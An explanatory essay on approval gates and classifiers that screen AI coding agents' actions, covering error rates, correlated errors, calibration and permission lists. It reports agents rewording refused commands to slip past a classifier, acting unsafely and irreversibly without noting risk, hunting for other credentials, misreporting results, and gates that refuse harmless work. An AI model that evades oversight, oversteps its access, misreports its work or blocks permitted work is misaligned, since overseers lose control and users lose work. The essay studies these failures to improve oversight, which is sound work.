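Adjusting a forecaster's probabilities to match past results helps only with possibilities the forecaster considered. If it never considered that the job might belong to a colleague, it has no probability to adjust. *SafeCommit* (2026) shows this with a controller that lists possible states of the world, drops the unlikely ones and checks whether an action is safe in the rest. When the experiment left the true state off the list about 10% of the time, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%, above the 5% target.

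When agents take unsafe actions, they often mention no risk. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes 65 unsafe actions that a judging model flagged in an audit. The agents had acknowledged no risk in 97% of them, and 75% were irreversible. The count varied with the judging model, but these patterns were stable.

An approval check can also fail when the forecast is right, as when Anthropic's auto mode classifier identified a danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

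### Rare danger and false alarms

Auto mode's published error rates are 17% missed harm and 0.4% false alarms. It might seem that nearly every refusal must then be correct, but that depends on how many of the proposed actions are dangerous. If d is the dangerous share, m the rate of missed harm and f the rate of false alarms, the share of refusals that are correct is:

d(1 − m) / (d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f)

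The table applies this to 100,000 actions that reach the gate.

| | 1 in 1,000 dangerous | 1 in 100 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct refusals | 83 | 830 |
| Missed harms | 17 | 170 |
| False alarms | about 400 | about 400 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | about 17% | about 68% |

When dangerous actions are rare, a classifier that wrongly refuses even a small share of harmless actions makes more false refusals than there are dangerous actions to refuse. The effect gets stronger as agents improve and propose fewer dangerous actions. If only 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, about 2% of refusals are correct, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

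The miss rate is uncertain, at roughly 9% to 30%. This has little effect on the share of refusals that are correct, which stays between 15% and 19% in the 1-in-1,000 case, but the number of missed harms could be from 9 to 30.

Wrong refusals matter less if the agent tries another approach. If the gate instead sent every refusal to a person, about five out of six interruptions would be unnecessary in the 1-in-1,000 case, and the person might stop reviewing the refusals carefully.

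Tests with many dangerous examples understate the share of alarms that would be false when danger is rare. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check agents' actions and tested it on 100 recorded runs, half of which involved unsafe behavior. It correctly labeled 88% of the unsafe runs and 76% of the safe ones, so 44 of its 56 alarms were correct. If only one run in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 1 alarm in 270 would be correct at the same error rates. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work, because half of the safe runs in the test contained a failed attack.

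### How misses accumulate

A 17% miss rate may sound tolerable for one dangerous action, but an agent that works for months will propose several. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k dangerous proposals gets through is:

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

With a miss rate of 17%, the chance of missing at least one of four dangerous proposals is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53%, if misses are independent. For ten proposals, it is about 84%. The chance for four proposals would be 31% with a miss rate of 9%, and 76% with a miss rate of 30%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, an agent makes four dangerous proposals in about 4,000 actions.

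The errors may not be independent. If an agent proposes nearly the same force-push four times, the classifier will probably make the same decision each time. In the extreme case, there is a 17% chance that all four pass, and otherwise none do. The average number of misses is 0.68 whether or not the errors are independent.

An agent that rewords a refused command until one version passes does worse than the formula suggests, because each attempt is another chance to find wording that the classifier misjudges.

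### Forecasters that make the same mistakes

Adding a second forecaster helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two forecasters each miss 17% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss about 2.9%. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is about 10%. With a correlation of 1, it is 17% and the second forecaster adds nothing.

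An agent and the model that checks it can make the same mistake. An agent might take a shared database for a test copy because its name contains "test", and a similar model that reads the same name may do the same. The checker could then miss a larger share of this agent's real mistakes than of a general collection of dangerous actions. In March 2026, auto mode's classifier ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it was closely related to the agents it checked.

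Researchers have measured how often language models make the same errors, mostly with multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

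A vote among models may therefore not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting doesn't show which model is right.

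These figures show that errors are shared, but they don't measure how strongly errors correlate in forecasts of harm. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer test. It found that models rate an action as less risky when the conversation presents it as their own earlier output than when it appears in a fresh conversation. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated. In one test with code, the AUROC for separating working from failing changes fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when the model rated its work in the same response that produced it.

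A developer who tests such a self-check on prepared examples will therefore overestimate how well it works in use. Asking for the rating in a fresh conversation removes much of the bias, though the model may still lack the fact that would reveal its mistake.

People's errors can be more independent of an automated checker's, and *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a weak checker improves safety if it catches what people overlook. But people and checkers can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's study, the professional testers stopped six of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, so some commands were evidently hard for both to catch.

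A second forecaster is more likely to catch different errors if it has different information, such as a record of who owns each job.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

A gate that misses fewer harms usually raises more false alarms, so the operator has to decide how many false alarms it is worth accepting to prevent one harm. Suppose a missed harm costs H, a false alarm costs F, and an action has probability p of being harmful. Allowing it costs pH on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)F. Refusing is cheaper when:

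p > F / (F + H)

If a false alarm wastes one minute on a retry and a missed harm wastes 40 hours, the gate should refuse any action with more than about a 0.04% chance of harm. A forecaster that can't distinguish 0.04% from 0.4% is not much use for applying that threshold.

Auto mode's classifier doesn't produce a probability, but an operator could compare running only its fast stage with running the full classifier. The fast stage alone misses 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions, compared with 17% for the full classifier, but its false-alarm rate is 8.5% instead of 0.4%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, using only the fast stage would prevent about 10 more harms per 100,000 actions and cause about 8,100 more false alarms.

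The fast stage alone is therefore the better choice if a missed harm does more damage than about 780 false alarms, which is 13 hours of lost work at one minute per false alarm. If 1 action in 100 is dangerous, that threshold falls to about 1.3 hours. Both figures are rough, because the two miss rates differ by only five or six actions in the set of 52.

The calculation also depends on the average loss from a missed harm, which is hard to estimate from experience when a few losses are enormous. Suppose, in an invented example, that 999 out of 1,000 missed harms each cause a loss of 4 hours and one causes a loss of 100,000 hours. The true average is about 104 hours. An operator who has recorded 100 missed harms has about a 90% chance of having seen only small ones, and would then estimate the average at 4 hours. Because that estimate is below the 13-hour break-even point, the operator would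 keep both stages, though the fast stage alone would be better at the true average.

Even the correct average is the same for a thousand losses of 104 hours as for one loss of 104,000 hours. A company can absorb the smaller losses over several years, but the single large one might put it out of business. The operator therefore needs a separate limit on the largest loss, such as the worst-case rule with a very low floor.

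### Harm from a sequence of harmless steps

A gate can assess each action correctly in isolation and still allow actions that cause harm in combination. For example, an employee might be allowed to see customers' names and purchases but not to send them together to a marketing partner. An agent could break that rule by opening the customer list, selecting some fields, filling in the partner's form and submitting it, even though each step would look routine.

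In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model detects such cases. They wrote 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end in the same action, but it breaks company policy in only one of them because of what happened earlier. In one pair, the agent publishes a product update. The update has the required approval in one workflow and lacks it in the other. The violations have four causes:

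- Ordinary facts become sensitive when the agent combines them.
- The information is going to the wrong recipient.
- A required approval is missing.
- The agent has drifted from what the user asked for.

A model that read only the final action and the policy detected 9% of the violations, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. The same model detected 96% when it also had the earlier steps and relevant records, and first had to work out the current state, such as what the form contained and who would receive it. It wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless counterparts.

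Rules that checked the whole history but didn't reconstruct the state still missed 92% of these violations. A language model that judged the current action missed 67%, and GuardAgent, which reasons about the run as a whole, missed 39%.

Cong and colleagues designed the violations to be invisible in the final action, so the 9% doesn't show how common such harm is in real work. They also measured policy breaches, which don't always hurt anybody. But they found a similar gap when they audited four weeks of work by an online retailer's marketing agent. Only 8% of its workflows ended in a policy violation, while their measure of unresolved risk, based on the accumulated state, was 61%. Part of the gap comes from drafts that contained restricted information but hadn't been sent yet.

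Agents that operate a screen have a similar difficulty. *SEAM* (2026) tests them on harm they can recognize only by combining information from several screens. Even when a sentence stated the danger, two agents designed for computer use carried out the harmful action in 72% and 51% of cases. Five proprietary models did so far less often, but three of them appeared safe partly because they left work undone, completing only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions.

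A gate can address this by keeping a record of what data the agent has read, where it has copied the data and what the user has approved. The forecaster then judges the next action against that record. This helps only if the record covers the facts the policy depends on.

### Meta's forecasts of code incidents

Few forecasters of harm are ever checked against what happened later. Meta checks its diff risk score this way. The score predicts whether a proposed change to Meta's code (a "diff") will cause a severe incident, such as an outage or a privacy failure.

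Meta used to stop nearly all code changes during sensitive periods such as Black Friday weekend, but now holds back only the riskiest. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) compared several models on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. The table shows the share of incidents each method would have caught. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

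| Changes held back | Random choice | Statistical model | Best language model | Held-back changes that caused an incident (best model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 0.3% |

The statistical model was a logistic regression that used facts such as the size of the change, the author's experience and whether the same file had been involved in an earlier incident. Meta had trained the best language model, which had 13 billion parameters, first on past code changes and then on which of them caused incidents. Without the second step, it caught fewer incidents than the regression.

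The forecasts are much better than chance, but holding back 5% of changes would still have missed about 74% of the incidents, and more than 99% of the changes held back would have been harmless. Meta can accept so many false alarms because the developer usually just waits until the freeze ends or asks a manager for an exception. It varies the threshold with how much harm an incident would do, from 5% on weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix problems, to 50% during periods of very high use.

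Meta (2025) says the score let developers release more than 10,000 changes during a major event in 2024 with minimal effect on its services. Amazon's Prime Video has tested a similar method to replace blanket freezes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that its best model caught 83% of risky changes on average. The complexity of the changed code predicted risk better than the number of lines did.

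Meta also uses the score to decide which changes need no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which combines the score with fixed exclusions, automated tests and a language model that reads the code. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify, but the threshold rises to the safest 50% for some automated sources with good records.

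RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and released about 332,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of this difference comes from how the changes were selected. In the 2024 test, the half of changes that the best model rated safer already had about one-eighth the incident rate of the other half. Adams and colleagues found no loss of safety after Meta raised one limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but they caution that other things may have changed at the same time.

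### What calibration would require for agents

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Meta's models show that a forecaster can be useful without being calibrated, because holding back the riskiest 5% of changes requires only a ranking. A gate that compares expected harm with an 8-hour limit does need calibrated probabilities.

Training can distort a model's predicted probabilities. Abreu and colleagues trained on one incident for every five harmless changes, compared with about one for every 430 in the original data, because incidents were too rare there to learn from. If the model learned the training ratio, a raw score of 50% would correspond to a real probability of about 1%. A developer can correct the score by multiplying its odds by the ratio of real to training odds, here (1/430) ÷ (1/5). Abreu and colleagues also warn that a model may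 give inconsistent scores if a developer simply asks it for a number.

Calibration also depends on reliable records of what happened. At Meta, experts review every severe incident and identify its cause. An operator of agents would have to record each forecast and the state it was based on, then score it only after the forecast period has ended. Some harm will still be missing from the records because, even at Meta, engineers may fix a fault before it counts as an incident, and it can be unclear which of several recent changes caused a problem.

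When a gate refuses an action, the action has no outcome that an operator could use to check the refusal. The operator can run some refused actions on a copy of the system or have people investigate a random sample of them. Without such checks, a gate that refuses too much may never be corrected.

Showing that an action rarely does harm also takes many observations. If an agent takes 3,000 actions of one kind and none does harm, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 1,000. RADAR partly addresses this by keeping a separate record for each set of instructions that generates code changes. To qualify, a set needs enough released changes over 60 days, no incidents, and few changes that engineers reversed or rejected.

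An agent's record may no longer apply when its developer replaces the model. *CURA* (2026) compares two systems that failed in different ways. One repeated actions, while the other produced normal-looking runs and then misreported the results. In both, observed behavior predicted failure better than the agent's own report. Repetition predicted failure well for the first system but not for the second, where the amount of text generated was the best signal. An operator would therefore have to choose the signals and set the thresholds again for each agent.

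Severity is harder to calibrate than probability because the largest losses have the fewest past cases to learn from. An expected-impact rule requires both estimates. Meta's score predicts whether a change will cause a severe incident, but not how much damage the incident will do.

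## Whether conservative defaults bring back the list

A gate needs a rule for actions whose consequences are too uncertain to forecast. The conservative default is to treat such an action as harmful and refuse it. Impact-based authorization was meant to avoid writing permissions in advance, but this default could lead back to a list in five steps:

1. The gate refuses an action unless it can establish that the harm is below the limit.
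2. It can't establish this for many useful actions, such as running an unfamiliar script or sending a file to a new supplier.
3. The refusals hold up work, so users and administrators add exceptions.
4. Each exception approves a kind of action in advance, without a forecast, which makes it a permission.
5. Nobody can foresee which exceptions an open-ended task will need, so the enumeration problem returns.

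The argument fails if a good forecaster can confidently predict the consequences of most useful actions, if agents can usually find another way to do a task after a refusal, or if exceptions can be general enough that nobody has to list kinds of action.

### Fail-safe defaults

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access by default. They called this principle fail-safe defaults and credited it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. A system that follows it lists the conditions for allowing access, instead of allowing access by default and listing the conditions for refusing it.

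They gave two reasons. Designers of a large system will fail to think carefully about some objects, and a neglected object is safer if nobody can reach it. Also, if a designer leaves something off a list of permissions, somebody who needs it soon finds out, but an omission from a list of prohibitions allows access that the system should refuse and may go unnoticed in normal use.

The second reason also helps explain how a list of exceptions would grow. Users notice a missing exception within minutes and add it, but an exception that is too broad causes no trouble until it lets something harmful through, so most corrections will make the list longer or broader. A gate that keeps refusing useful work also violates another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, which requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly.

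In a traditional system, an action stays forbidden until somebody adds a permission. Under a conservative default for forecasts, an action that the gate refused as uncertain can become acceptable without a new permission once the forecaster has more information. For example, if new information shows that every old branch has been merged, the gate can allow the branches to be deleted under the same rule that previously blocked the deletion.

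### The exceptions users wrote

By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which covers every command that starts Python. A Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs, so such a rule allows almost anything.

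The 5% and 43% could be shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. On the first reading, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had an almost unlimited one. On the second, about half did, which is roughly 24% of all active users.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One settings file contained a standing approval for `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex session with no sandbox and no approvals.

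These users were mostly trying to avoid prompts, which can appear for routine commands as well as risky ones. The figures therefore don't show how many exceptions a gate with good forecasts would need. They do show that people who get too many interruptions give up least privilege by writing a short list of nearly unlimited permissions, rather than the long, precise list that the argument predicts.

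OpenAI advises Codex users to write narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, rather than one for all `python` or `curl` commands. It warns that broad rules often remove the boundary that Auto-review is supposed to guard. But an open-ended task will eventually need commands that narrow rules don't cover. OpenAI also suggests adjusting the sandbox if too many ordinary actions need review, for example by letting the agent write to one more folder. That is still an exception, but it covers every command that writes to that folder, including ones the user hasn't thought of.

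### The lists inside auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest user rules, such as one that allows every Python command, so its classifier judges each of those commands. Narrow rules still apply, and the broad ones take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. A model's judgment therefore replaces part of the users' lists, but Claude Code needs its own list of which rules to suspend, and that list is incomplete.

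The classifier has lists of its own. Anthropic supplies defaults for three of them, and users can change all three.

| List | Default contents | Likely error if an entry is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted places | The git repository the user is working in | The classifier refuses a harmless transfer |
| Block rules | More than twenty kinds of harmful action | The classifier allows a harmful action |
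| Exceptions | A few harmless cases that match a block rule | The classifier refuses a useful action |

The four groups of block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier first compares an action with these rules, then checks the exceptions, and finally considers what the user asked for.

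The list of trusted places follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle. The classifier treats any destination not on the list as a possible leak, and Anthropic says most organizations need to fill in only this list. The block rules instead name what to refuse, so a harm that nobody named can get through unless the classifier stops the action because the user never authorized it.

The exceptions have the weaknesses of any static rule. One default lets the agent install packages that the project already declares, for example with `pip install -r requirements.txt`. Willison pointed out that this offers no protection if the file doesn't fix the version of each package. The command may then install a newer version that an attacker has tampered with, as had happened that morning with LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The rule would still allow the install because the file lists the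 package, even though its contents have changed since somebody judged it safe.

Lists written by different people can also conflict. A developer's exception can override one of the organization's ordinary block rules, so an organization that wants a firm limit has to write a static deny rule. Anthropic has since added hard-deny rules, which the classifier is designed to enforce even when the user asks for the action. By default, these rules cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

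Despite these lists, auto mode users don't seem to need to keep adding exceptions. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary tool calls is low, and at Gusto, a company that uses it, about 10% of sessions include a refusal. But auto mode also allows some actions whose effects the classifier can't determine, including running scripts it hasn't read. If it refused all of these, users would probably need many more exceptions.

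### Listing harms instead of actions

One reply to the argument is that a list of harmful effects can be much shorter than a list of actions. Suppose an agent has 20 tools and a company has 500 resources, such as folders, databases and mailboxes. A list of every combination of tool and resource needs 20 × 500 = 10,000 entries. If an action's danger depends on the action before it, a list of every pair of successive actions needs 10,000², or 100 million, entries.

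Suppose a designer names five kinds of harm: destroying data, disclosing it, weakening security, spending money and disrupting other people's work. The designer then labels each resource with one of four levels of importance. One rule for each combination of harm and importance makes 20 rules. With the 500 labels, the total is 520 entries.

| | List of actions | List of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Entries at the start | 10,000 | 20 rules and 500 labels |
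| Added for a new tool | 500 | 0, if its harms are of a known kind |
| Added for a new database | 20 | 1 label |

The list of actions grows with the number of tools multiplied by the number of resources. The list of harms grows only with the number of resources. OpenAI's summary of what Auto-review blocks is shorter still, with four classes of action:

- sending private data or secrets to untrusted destinations
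- searching for passwords and other credentials
- weakening security broadly or persistently
- destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage

The list can be this short because the forecaster predicts what each action will do. A deletion command, a Python script and a database migration can all destroy data, and one rule covers all three only if the forecaster predicts that loss in each case. Some errors that used to come from gaps in the list now come from bad forecasts.

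A list of harms can also be incomplete. An agent might send a customer an accurate but insulting email, which fits none of the five kinds of harm in the example. The designer could set the gate to refuse any effect that isn't on a list, but almost every action has some unlisted effect, even if only a new line in a log. The gate would then refuse nearly everything until somebody listed the harmless effects too.

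### Rules for cases nobody listed

A second reply is that a model can apply a general rule to a case the rule's author never considered. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent wanted to share a script for debugging and wrote a command to publish it as a GitHub Gist, a web page for sharing pieces of code. A rule against sending internal data outside the company covers this without mentioning Gists. In another, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. Auto mode would block the search because the tokens might have been meant for a different task.

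Anthropic also describes actions that auto mode did stop. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Nobody would have listed these exact actions in advance. But Anthropic chose these examples because the classifier succeeded. Independent tests with ambiguous requests found that it missed most of the actions it should have stopped.

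*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained model with hand-written rules as gates for agents that operate mobile phones. On 150 harmful tasks, the rules intervened unnecessarily 46.2% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the trained system, also called CORA. On 150 harmless tasks, CORA's rate was 0.4%. These results support the claim that a model can interrupt people less often than fixed rules do.

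The results on harm are harder to interpret. CORA's harm rate on the harmful tasks was 4.4%, compared with 24.4% for the rules, but the same agent's rate was only 3.6% with no gate. A gate that only stops actions shouldn't make an agent more harmful. The rate may count only the actions that still ran, in which case blocking many harmless ones would raise it. On a second benchmark, CORA flagged 76.5% of the unsafe cases but also 53.9% of the safe ones, so a model may apply its rule to new cases and still be far too cautious about them.

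Some cases also depend on facts that no general rule contains. A model can interpret "do not send company data outside" correctly and still be unable to determine whether an unfamiliar web address belongs to the company. Auto mode gets this information from its list of trusted places.

### After a refusal

The argument also assumes that refusals hold up work, but many gates help the agent continue. Like SafePred, the gate in *OSGuard* (2026) sends the agent a brief reason for each refusal, and the agent then proposes something else.

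Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the refusals it receives. Suppose a retry takes one minute and waiting for a user takes 30. With the four retries and three stops in OpenAI's illustration, the average delay per refusal would be (4 × 1 + 3 × 30) ÷ 7, or about 13 minutes, instead of 30 if every refusal required waiting for the user. Users would have less reason to add exceptions, but most of the remaining delay would come from the three stops.

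Asking a person for approval doesn't have to create a standing permission either. Someone who approves the deletion of three named branches has approved only that deletion. But people get tired of approving actions one at a time. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Sometimes there is no safer route. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) uses control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, to state when a guardrail can keep an agent safe. The agent must be in a state from which at least one course of action avoids failure. The conservative default assumes that refusing is such a course of action. But if an agent has taken a payment system offline halfway through a migration, refusing the next step may leave customers unable to pay.

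Recovery also weakens one of Saltzer and Schroeder's reasons for refusing by default. They expected people to notice a wrong refusal quickly. If the agent switches to a slower route without telling the user, the user may never find out that the gate refused a harmless action, and nobody will correct the mistake.

### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give the conservative default a mathematical form. Their forecaster keeps a set of competing theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that an action will do harm. Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any observations. The forecaster then uses Bayes' rule, which favors theories that predicted what was observed, to update each prior to a new probability called the posterior.

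The theories are like a committee in which one unknown member is right. The committee's average estimate of the harm may be too low if that member is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's. The gate therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

To decide which theories are plausible, the designer chooses a number α between 0 and 1, and the forecaster ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set A if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is then:

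P(harm | true theory) ≤ max { P(harm | theory i) : i in A }

If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action at every time.

Here is how this could apply to the remote branches, with invented numbers.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the deletion destroys work |
|---|---|---|
| Every branch has been merged | 90% | 0.1% |
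| One has unmerged work, but its author has a copy | 8% | 2% |
| One holds the only copy of somebody's work | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 2%. If α is 0.05, the third theory drops out because its posterior is below 5%, and the bound is 2%. If α is 0.01, the third theory stays and the bound is 90%. A gate that allows at most a 5% chance of harm would approve the deletion when α is 0.05 and refuse it when α is 0.01.

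The guarantee requires a much smaller α than either of these. If the true theory had a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. A theory with a posterior of 1 in 20,000 can then determine the outcome, and for almost any action, somebody can think of a theory this unlikely in which the action does serious harm. More data doesn't always help, because a theory in which the next deletion will be the first harmful one fits every harmless deletion so far.

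Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game with ten actions and up to 25 turns. The average reward of each action depended on a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 equally likely at the start. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most profitable actions were also the most dangerous. When α was close to 0, the gate blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the gate seldom blocked anything. At values in between, the gate did about as well as one that used the average of the theories. With 1,024 patterns, a 95% guarantee again needs an α below about 0.00005, which is so close to 0 that the gate blocks nearly every action.

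The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is in the set. If no theory includes the billing program that reads a table once a quarter, the bound for deleting that table may be far too low. The forecaster must have a definition of harm, calculate the posteriors accurately and find the most pessimistic plausible theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues list these calculations as open problems, along with limiting how much the gate overestimates harm.

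### Later attempts to limit caution

A newer paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), changes what happens when the forecaster is uncertain. It describes a gate that compares the odds of harm if the system gives an output with the odds if it withholds it. If giving the output raises the odds too much, the gate withholds it, which can trigger a safe fallback. The comparison accounts for the harm that doing nothing can cause. But the paper's main theorem is about how likely training is to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and those shortages are often why an action is uncertain.

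In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands control to a trusted mentor when it is too uncertain. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks toward zero over time, and that the agent's own policy won't cause any given event that has a simple description until a mentor has caused it. Mentors' past actions therefore work somewhat like a list of permissions that grows from examples instead of being written in advance. The method needs an available, trustworthy mentor, and the paper leaves a computable version to future work.

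CORA instead lets the user choose how much harm to accept. It gives each proposed action a risk score and runs the action if the score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, it uses n earlier actions that people or software have labeled harmful or harmless. If h is the number of harmful ones at or below the threshold, CORA picks the highest threshold for which:

(h + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the user's limit on harm, not the plausibility setting in the previous method. With 999 earlier actions and a limit of 1%, at most nine harmful actions may fall at or below the threshold. The expected share of new proposals that are both harmful and executed is then at most 1%.

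Feng and colleagues describe this as a limit on the share of executed actions that are harmful, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including refused ones. If the gate refuses half of all proposals, up to 2% of the actions that run could be harmful. The guarantee also requires new actions to come from the same mix as the earlier ones, which is doubtful for an open-ended task. It counts a lost draft and a lost database equally, so a user who worries about rare disasters would still need a separate rule for them.

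### What still has to be listed

Conservative defaults don't have to bring back the list of actions. Auto mode and Auto-review both work from a short description of harmful effects and use a model to decide whether a new command would have one of them. The model makes mistakes, but an administrator doesn't have to think of every command that could publish a file.

Conservative defaults do bring back a list of local facts that a model can't work out from the action or from general knowledge, such as which destinations the company trusts, which data is confidential and which resources matter most. These facts correspond to the 500 labels in the earlier example. Unlike the steps of an open-ended task, most of them exist before the agent starts, so an administrator can record them once and use them for many tasks. Claude Code's `/auto-mode-setup` command generates entries for the list of trusted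 places.

The enumeration problem remains for facts that come up only during the task. An agent investigating a slow website may trace the fault to an outside hosting company and need to send it a log. If nobody has listed that company, the gate can't determine whether the company's contract allows it to receive customer data. The gate has to refuse the action or request approval, just as a system based on least privilege would. This should happen less often than with a list of commands, because an agent probably needs new commands far more often than it deals with new business partners.

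Some exceptions also amount to permissions in the old sense. When an operator lets an agent install any declared package, nobody forecasts what each package will do, and the operator accepts the risk for the whole class. An agent needs more of these exceptions when the forecaster is weak or the limit is strict, and if both are true, they could cover most of its work. An operator can reduce their number by restricting what an action can affect. If the agent installs the package in a disposable sandbox that contains no secrets and can reach only the package server, even a malicious package can do little damage.
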